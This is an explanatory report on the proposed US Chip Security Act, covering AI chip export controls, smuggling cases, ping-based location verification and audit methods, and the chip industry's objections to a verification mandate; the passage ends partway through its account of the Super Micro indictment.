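# Industry opposition to mandatory location verification for AI chips, and how lobbying shapes export controls

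## What is a chip location verification mandate, and why has Congress proposed one?

A chip location verification mandate is a legal requirement to be able to check where an exported AI chip is after its sale, or at least to confirm that it is not in a country where American law forbids it. The United States has no general requirement of this kind today, but the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would create one. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a check against diversion, which is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not cover. Chip makers and their trade associations have objected on technical and commercial grounds.

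On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The NDAA is the annual defence bill and often carries other measures. As of 5 December negotiators had not published the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

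### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor first developed for video games. The developer of a leading model may use many thousands of chips at once. Nvidia is the dominant designer, and AMD is its main American rival.

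Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The United States has applied them to the most capable AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The usual argument for these controls is military. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that advanced chips already drive what happens on battlefields and that the country needs confidence that its exports do not reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues more broadly that the controls let the United States influence how the most advanced AI develops.

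The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Exporters of controlled AI chips apply to BIS for a licence, with no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The limits on sales to China have varied. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, and Congress is now trying to keep out Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling the H200 to China, The Business Times reported.

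Location verification is useful only while some chips remain off limits. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in Transformer's 2025 explainer *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and doubted that the government would keep caring about China's access to chips. Congress has since moved towards tighter limits. The defence package is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

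### From the designer to the data centre

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. Nvidia and AMD design their chips and pay other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to fabricate them. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE then mount the chips in computers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from a server builder, and others through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers. They supply resellers, most of which are small firms, scattered across the world.

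The last stop is a data centre, whose owner may use the chips or rent out their computing power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that servers often sit in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

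BIS decides on a licence before any of this happens, based on the declared buyer, quantity, destination and use. The licence therefore contains no information about where the chip is a year later. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer in total, but not how many the customer still has. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald point to one exception: foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance, as "Data Center Validated End Users", must keep such logs and report twice a year.

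Smugglers exploit this gap. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Because the first export can be lawful, stricter checks on the first buyer's paperwork may not reveal anything wrong.

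In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted, though newspapers had already reported a trade in diverted chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang conceded to Scott, with regret, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Few people now dispute that diversion occurs, but they disagree about how much of it a mandate would catch and what drawbacks it would have.

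### Who is liable after a resale

In principle, American export law applies to a chip wherever it goes, so a foreign firm that resells one to a forbidden buyer breaks the law. BIS can fine the firm without anyone's permission. A criminal case is harder because the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. Proving what happened may also require a foreign company's records or a visit to its premises, which Avellar and Grunewald consider impractical in many cases unless the other government cooperates. BIS may also have nobody left to fine if the reseller was a shell company.

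The American seller is easier to reach but seldom liable. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. The term is somewhat broader here than in everyday speech. BIS guidance requires exporters to inquire when a transaction raises a "red flag", and they may not "self-blind" by avoiding information that would reveal a problem. But a seller several transactions away from the smuggler may never see a red flag. Huang told the senators that the smuggling takes place "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

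Nvidia's own inspections of its chip shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer, gave it enough reason to stop selling to the company but did not establish where the chips had gone. Huang testified that Nvidia looked into the shipments until it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times.

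A mandatory check would produce information that the seller could not avoid having. A failed check would presumably count as a red flag, and the seller would have to start asking questions. The mandate therefore matters for liability as well as detection, which may be part of why companies dislike it.

BIS could in theory do the checking itself, but it is small for the job and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027. They conclude that the most workable methods rely on private companies, either exporters or independent auditors, alongside BIS. The Chip Security Act takes largely the same approach.

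### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 as H.R. 3447. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven co-sponsors: Bill Foster, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Rick Crawford, Ted Lieu, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer. Including Huizenga, the sponsors are four Republicans and four Democrats. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, leads the Senate version, S. 1705.

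The sponsors' main aim is to stop smuggling, but they also suggested that exporters could benefit. The original version of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* states in its findings that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. A later version keeps this idea and would require Commerce to tell Congress whether any controls could be loosened for chips with a security mechanism.

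That later version is U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in the summer of 2026. It is not the final NDAA text, though people involved in the negotiations told Bloomberg that the bill had changed little. The amendment covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under certain entries in the US export control list, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers. It exempts products that their makers did not design or market for data centres, such as gaming cards, as well as ordinary central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to manufacturers like TSMC that only fabricate other companies' designs.

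Each covered chip that goes abroad, or that changes hands abroad, would need a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this need not be anything in the chip. The amendment accepts:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, by a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another operator that Commerce considers reliable, with the American companies also having to certify that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, through to repair and disposal;
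- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place times a chip's reply and so limits how far away the chip can be;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

Commerce would choose among these methods and could vary the requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion. A large American cloud company might satisfy the rule with attestations alone, while a little-known buyer in a country with a record of smuggling might face audits, pings or both.

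The bill does not prescribe a tracking device, although politicians often describe it as if it did. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports it, said that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged". The confusion is understandable because the original bill called for "location verification" on every covered chip, though it left the technique open. The June amendment calls only for a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". It also contains rules of construction, which state what the law must not be read to require. Under these rules, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to demand a kill switch, which lets someone disable a device remotely, geofencing, which makes a device stop or limit its work outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location verification.

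The definition of a destination of concern narrows the duty further, because it covers only countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. If a reseller moves chips from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, that may well breach the export rules, but a check could satisfy the bill without detecting the move as long as Thailand is not a destination of concern.

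Congress is concerned about remote use of chips as well as their location. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott also complains about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass any location check. Other measures address remote use, including provisions of the AI Overwatch Act and a Commerce Department rule of November 2026.

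Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it has in mind, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalize them. If a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, the final rule could require the company to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. CBO expects the extra work at BIS to require the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

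### Supporters, opponents and the objections

The sponsors present the bill as carrying out the administration's policy. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, as quoted by Transformer. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that the Chip Security Act advances the plan by implementing location verification. That reading is generous, because the plan recommended exploring an option and a legal requirement goes much further. Huizenga said that the administration had given technical assistance on the bill, but as of July 2026 it had not taken a public position, according to an article reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

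Outside Congress, the bill's supporters include FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Rocco welcomed the bill's inclusion in the Senate's defence package in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Some supporters of a mandate think this one is too weak. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, complains in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, and argues that they should come at random or at very short notice.

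On the other side are Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US chip trade association, of which Nvidia is a member. AMD would face the same requirements as Nvidia. In July 2025 SIA, the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The case that chip makers and their associations have made against a mandate comes down to five objections:

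- Location checks on chips are untested and may not be technically feasible.
- Smugglers could evade the checks easily, so the mandate would not achieve its purpose.
- A function that lets an outsider verify a chip could become a backdoor, a hidden or reserved way into the device that bypasses its owner's control.
- The checks would be burdensome and would cost companies more than they are worth.
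- Foreign customers would lose trust in American chips and buy from competitors such as China's Huawei.

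## Can chip makers verify where a chip is?

In March 2026, John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), opposed the Chip Security Act. He wrote in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that SIA could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Other critics have made stronger and weaker versions of this claim. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued within weeks of the bill's introduction that location tracking was not currently a viable solution. Former staffers told the news site Semafor that Nvidia had said to congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips could not be done and would take entirely new technology; their account appears in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The trade group TechNet wrote more cautiously that location checks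 are "largely untested at scale".

A working prototype shows that a method is feasible, but not that it will work on millions of chips in other people's data centres. It therefore matters whether the industry's claims are about feasibility or about use at that scale.

The technical dispute is almost entirely about one part of the bill, ping-based location verification. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as "novel", meaning that nobody uses it to enforce export controls yet but existing technology would support it. They rate audits, in which people go to a data centre and count chips, as an established practice.

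### How ping-based verification works

AI chips do not contain GPS receivers, and GPS would not be a good basis for enforcement anyway because people can fake its signals. Ping-based verification relies instead on the fact that signals take time to travel. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the answer takes. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a protocol that goes roughly like this:

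1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, which is a long number that no other chip has. A matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.
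5. The server converts the elapsed time into a distance.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the operator of the system combines their results.

The signature is a form of cryptographic attestation, a chip's proof of its identity. Without it, any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The challenge has to be random because an owner who could predict it could have the chip sign the answers in advance and leave them on a machine close to the server.

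The distance calculation is simple. If *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, then the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ (*v* × *t*) / 2

The delay is divided by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away, in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre, however good its connection.

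Real replies are slower than the formula's minimum because cables do not run in straight lines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server may be in Shenzhen or just down the road on a congested network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. This is safe for enforcement, but it burdens honest customers who have bad connections.

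One complication is that ordinary fibre is not the fastest way to send a signal. Light slows down in glass, while radio and laser links through the air or through space carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. A chip in Shenzhen with such a link the whole way could in principle answer Singapore in a little over 17 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, as Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, do when they derive the maximum distance from the speed of light. The greatest possible distances at the two speeds are:

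| Time until the reply | Over ordinary fibre (200 km per ms) | At the speed of light in a vacuum (300 km per ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Many geolocation methods use how long replies usually take on a particular network to estimate the likeliest distance, rather than a hard limit like this one. O'Gara and colleagues cite some that use a fixed ratio of delay to distance and others that adjust for routing and congestion. These estimates are usually tighter than the limit, but they can be too high or too low. A smuggler with an unusually direct private line, for example, could appear closer than they are. For enforcement, the hard limit seems the better choice wherever it is tight enough to be useful.

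### How precise the check has to be

The June amendment to the bill would require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, such as China. The mechanism would not have to identify the building, or even the country, where the chip is. This makes verification much easier in some places than in others.

Singapore is one of the places where a chip's location is easy to check. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is a little under 2,000 km away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or mainland China, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A data centre in Singapore will normally reply in a few milliseconds. The same server could cover Johor, the Malaysian data-centre hub across the strait. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places with a high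 risk of diversion, and the main data-centre areas of all three are hundreds of kilometres or more from China, which makes the check easier.

Location would be much harder to verify in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China at the higher speed, a server in the city would need a reply in less than a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign the challenge. For customers close to a restricted border, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite-based methods. Under the Chip Security Act, an audit would also be enough.

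One benefit of adding landmark servers is better coverage. Suppose a chip in Bangkok answers a server in Singapore in 30 milliseconds. Over fibre, the chip could be up to 3,000 km from Singapore, a range that includes much of southern China. If a server in Bangkok then gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of Bangkok (450 km if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum), so it cannot be in China. One nearby server is enough to rule China out, even when the reply to Singapore is slow.

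Extra landmark servers also protect against a faulty or hostile one. The operator can draw a circle around each landmark and look for the region where all the circles overlap. If there is no such region, the result is impossible and someone should investigate. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more elaborate protocol that still gives a sound answer when attackers control some of the landmarks. They also suggest checking the timing against the route that messages take through the internet and against internet providers' records, although they do not consider these checks sufficient on their own.

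It is less clear how well this would work on real networks around China. O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in and around countries under export controls as an open research question. Physics prevents a chip in Shenzhen from passing a strict test in Singapore, but a data centre that reports its location truthfully could also fail.

### What companies and researchers have built

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have successfully prototyped the basic method on Nvidia's H100, a chip from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. They call the prototype "rudimentary" and don't describe the test or give figures for its accuracy, so it is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but little more.

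Nvidia's own work is better evidence. By December 2025 the company had built and privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip is processing it and let the chip prove its identity. An Nvidia official said the software would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. That is not very precise, but sources told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. The software is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported claim to congressional staff earlier that year that tracking would need entirely new technology.

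Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its in-house Tensor chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If this is true, at least one large company considers chip tracking worthwhile. But Alphabet owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network, and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations. Nvidia would have to verify chips it doesn't own, and the customers who matter most for enforcement are the ones who might lie about where the chips are.

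A dishonest customer could try to extract a chip's secret key and copy it to a decoy in Singapore, which would sign the challenges while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, who might use laboratory tools like focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes to get the key. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key.

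Tee and Happel's method works because manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes the many processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the counter's value when it arrives, and over many rounds these values form a record of the order in which the units arrived. This record is the chip's fingerprint. The server also sends a number, called a seed, which sets random delays in the race. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner cannot record one answer and replay it for every later check.

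To test the idea, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through the cloud provider vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For every chip and seed, eight of the ten runs served as references and two as tests. The reference run that most resembled a test run came from the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of test runs, they identified the chip correctly every time, though the 95% confidence interval for that result goes down to 98.5% because the sample was small.

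This is a good result for an early experiment, but Tee and Happel used the replies only to identify a chip, not to locate it. The program's running time would make locating it difficult. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the minimum delay between Singapore and Shenzhen is 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of the running time. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and say the running time has to be consistent and hard to shorten. An on-chip key is much quicker, so for now it remains the more practical basis for a distance check, despite the risk that the key could be extracted.

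They list other gaps. Nobody knows whether the fingerprints stay the same after a chip has been shipped overseas, gone through several power cycles or run at a different temperature, and the method would need tests on far more than 24 chips. It depends on recording each chip's fingerprints before sale. Chips already abroad would presumably have to provide their first fingerprints remotely, when the manufacturer could no longer be sure which chip was sending them.

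### Which parts need only firmware

The basic system does not seem to require Nvidia to redesign its recent chips, although Neuffer's phrase "on-chip mechanisms" may suggest that it would. Avellar and Grunewald describe the work on the chip as a firmware and software update. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device, and a manufacturer can usually update it after the sale. The update would give each chip a unique secret key, store the key in a secure component, open a narrow channel for challenges and replies, and add software to communicate with the landmark servers. Chip makers would set up these servers in or near the main data-centre hubs.

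Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to verify a chip's location was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

It is less certain that older chips can support location verification. The Nvidia official quoted in Republic World said that Blackwell chips have more security features for attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell first and was still examining its options for the others. The H100 prototype suggests that a basic version is possible on Hopper, but firmware cannot add secure key storage to a chip whose hardware lacks it. A rule that covered every controlled chip ever exported would be much harder to meet than one that started with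 new sales.

Stronger versions of the check would need new hardware. To keep its key secret from an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory, a chip would need physical protection designed in from the start. Satellite-based location would require antennas at the data centre and possibly a secure clock near the chip, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The bill does not call for hardware changes, so it does not depend on these stronger versions.

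Almost all of the evidence so far concerns Nvidia. Neither the reported prototype nor the fingerprinting experiment used AMD's chips. SIA also represents other companies, and some of them may be further from being able to verify where their chips are.

### What Nvidia told members of Congress

Nvidia is best placed to know what its chips can do, but people in Congress give different accounts of what it has told them. On 12 November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the anti-smuggling measures in the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster as saying that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

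This is the recollection of one participant, Foster, who co-sponsors the bill. He said the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster also did not ask them why the company had not adopted such tools voluntarily if they were technically possible. It is also unclear what "this" referred to. The bill also accepts inspections and company attestations, so someone at Nvidia could have thought the bill workable without believing pings would work on every chip.

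In Freedom Bunker, by contrast, the former staffers remember Nvidia saying in 2025 that chip makers could not meet the location requirement, and that even with new technology, smugglers could easily spoof the tracking to make a chip appear to be somewhere it was not. Their account is anonymous and no stronger as evidence than Foster's. Both accounts could be true if Foster spoke to engineers and the staffers spoke to lobbyists, or if the conversations took place at different times.

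Nvidia's public actions are better evidence than either account. The company built location software in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate that technology in development would let Nvidia verify the location and identity of its processors, according to El Día's *Nvidia bajo presión*.

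At the same hearing, Huang blamed smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track, The Korea Times reported. Following a chip on paper through distributors and resellers is difficult, but a ping only requires the chip to respond from wherever it is, and nobody needs to know who sold it to whom.

### From a prototype to millions of chips

Ping-based verification on recent Nvidia chips is now better described as "untested" than as "potentially infeasible", if "untested" means that nobody has tried it on millions of chips whose owners may want to cheat. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News, which is far beyond a prototype. But that is the number of chips the tool covers, not the number of location checks they have passed. Nvidia also let customers choose whether to install the software, so smugglers are unlikely to have done so.

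O'Gara and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the protocols can handle millions of chips. The message volume is probably manageable, since pinging a million chips once a day would take about 12 challenges per second, or a few times that with several landmark servers. Dealing with chips that fail the check for innocent reasons would be harder. If one honest chip in a thousand failed on a given day, somebody would have to explain a thousand failures. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need only about ten extra employees for the whole programme, so the companies would have to do most of that work.

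Some chips will also stop responding because they have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, roughly 4,500 in a million chips would fail each year. A smuggler could claim that a missing chip had failed, unless the owner had to hand over the broken chip or otherwise account for it.

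Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. Servers can sit in their boxes for months, as Huang told the Senate, and a chip's failure to reply during that time would be weak evidence of diversion.

TechNet argues that continuous location checks assume a network connection, which air-gapped data centres deliberately lack. Avellar and Grunewald describe periodic checks at the request of BIS, not continuous ones, but the objection is still correct for these sites because they cannot answer even occasional pings from outside. They would need audits or attestations instead.

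SIA's objection to a blanket mandate is sound if the bill would require pings everywhere, because nobody has shown that they work everywhere. The version that Avellar and Grunewald quote called for location verification by "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment, which already allowed some flexibility. The June text from Huizenga (2026) allows much more. Commerce would first assess possible mechanisms, in consultation with the public and other departments, and could then accept audits or attestations where pings were unsuitable. It could, for example, require pings for new Blackwell chips in Singapore and Malaysia and rely on inspections for air-gapped sites and older hardware. Commerce might still demand too much too soon, particularly as it would have only 270 days to propose its rules. Companies therefore have reason to want a trial period and a say in the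 assessment, but that complaint is much narrower than the one in SIA's statement.

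## How easily could smugglers evade location checks?

A location check that works on honest customers' chips may still fail against a smuggler who tries to defeat it. If smugglers can do so easily, a mandate would burden lawful buyers and catch almost no smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made this case in an article on the original Chip Security Act, warning that location technologies can be "brittle and untested at scale". According to the Center, people can easily fake both the location a device reports, usually from GPS, and the location a server infers from the surrounding network. It considers timing-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reports in *The Chip Security Act* (2025) that Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof.

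Smugglers can also keep a chip offline, so that it never has to answer a ping, instead of faking its location. A determined government can pay for laboratories and private network links that a small broker could not afford, and can change its methods whenever the checks improve.

The critics are right that self-reported and network-based locations can be faked. IAPS's 2024 report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, puts the cost of faking GPS signals at as little as $200 and advises against relying on these methods alone. But the bill doesn't require either method, and its supporters mostly propose timing-based checks. Precision also matters less than the Center suggests, because the checks only need to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. A separate, unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research with a median error under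 100 km. That would be precise enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but probably not Hanoi, which is much closer to the Chinese border.

The Center also points out that a Chinese shell company could control a chip in Singapore. As with remote rental, catching this requires checking the customer rather than the chip's location.

### How the checks compare

The June amendment would let Commerce accept on-site audits, attestations by operators, pings, or any other method it finds reliable enough. Avellar and Grunewald rated the effectiveness of most of the candidate methods with three kinds of adversary in mind: well-resourced organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies or intermediaries, and firms that exist mainly to broker forbidden sales. "High" means that all three would find a method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated adversary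 has ways around it, and "low" means that a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone.

| Check | Rating | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Sales to forbidden buyers, and quantities that do not match the licence | Forged papers and most foreign resales |
| Attestation by the operator | Not rated | Losses that an honest operator notices | Lies by the operator |
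| Remote video | Medium | Missing equipment | Staged rooms and synthetic video |
| On-site inspection | High | Missing chips, and sites too small to hold them | Convincing replicas, and chips that leave after the visit |
| Random return request | High | Chips that the owner cannot produce at short notice | Chips that are not on a register |
| Ping | High | Installed chips that cannot show they are near a permitted place | Chips that are offline, and decoys with a stolen key |

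Avellar and Grunewald write that their ratings reflect their own judgement, not empirical testing. Their high rating for pings looks generous, since IAPS had concluded in 2024 that even moderately advanced adversaries could manipulate timing-based methods. Avellar and Grunewald also rate on-site inspection highly, although they describe a case in which smugglers allegedly staged fake equipment for inspectors. The ratings are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting how often each would catch a smuggler.

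### Documents, attestations and video

A document check compares the licence, invoices, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts for a sample of chips. It can show that an American company sold directly to a forbidden buyer, or that the quantities do not match. Its main weakness is that smugglers write some of the documents.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area man, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and falsely labeled them on the shipping papers, using terms such as "adapter modules". An auditor who compared the papers might have found nothing wrong. Investigating the buyer would have revealed more, because Hsu's company had almost no assets and received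 more than $50 million in transfers linked to China. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks as medium, but these only help before a sale.

Attestations depend on the operator's honesty. They can reveal theft by an employee or an outsider, which an honest operator has good reason to report, but not a diversion that the operator arranged. The amendment limits this risk by accepting attestations only from American companies and others that Commerce trusts. IAPS similarly thinks that easily faked location reports are probably good enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, but not for one with a strong incentive to cheat. A large American cloud company is probably in the first group, and occasional spot checks would give it another reason to be careful.

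Remote video is cheaper than sending inspectors, but the company under inspection controls what is in front of the camera, and AI tools can generate a false live feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor should control the encrypted stream and make requests that staff cannot prepare for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras could be placed in view of one another, so that tampering with one would be recorded by another. These measures work better against synthetic video than against a good replica in a real room.

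BIS could also ask owners to send in their chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet. Embassy and consulate staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and BIS would need a register of who owns each chip.

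### The Super Micro case

The industry has focused its objections on mechanisms in the chip, which on-site audits don't require. But a criminal case against three people associated with Super Micro, the California server builder, suggests that smugglers can deceive auditors too.

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a board member and senior vice president. Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

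Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. In the Department of Justice's account, the $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers. The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips.

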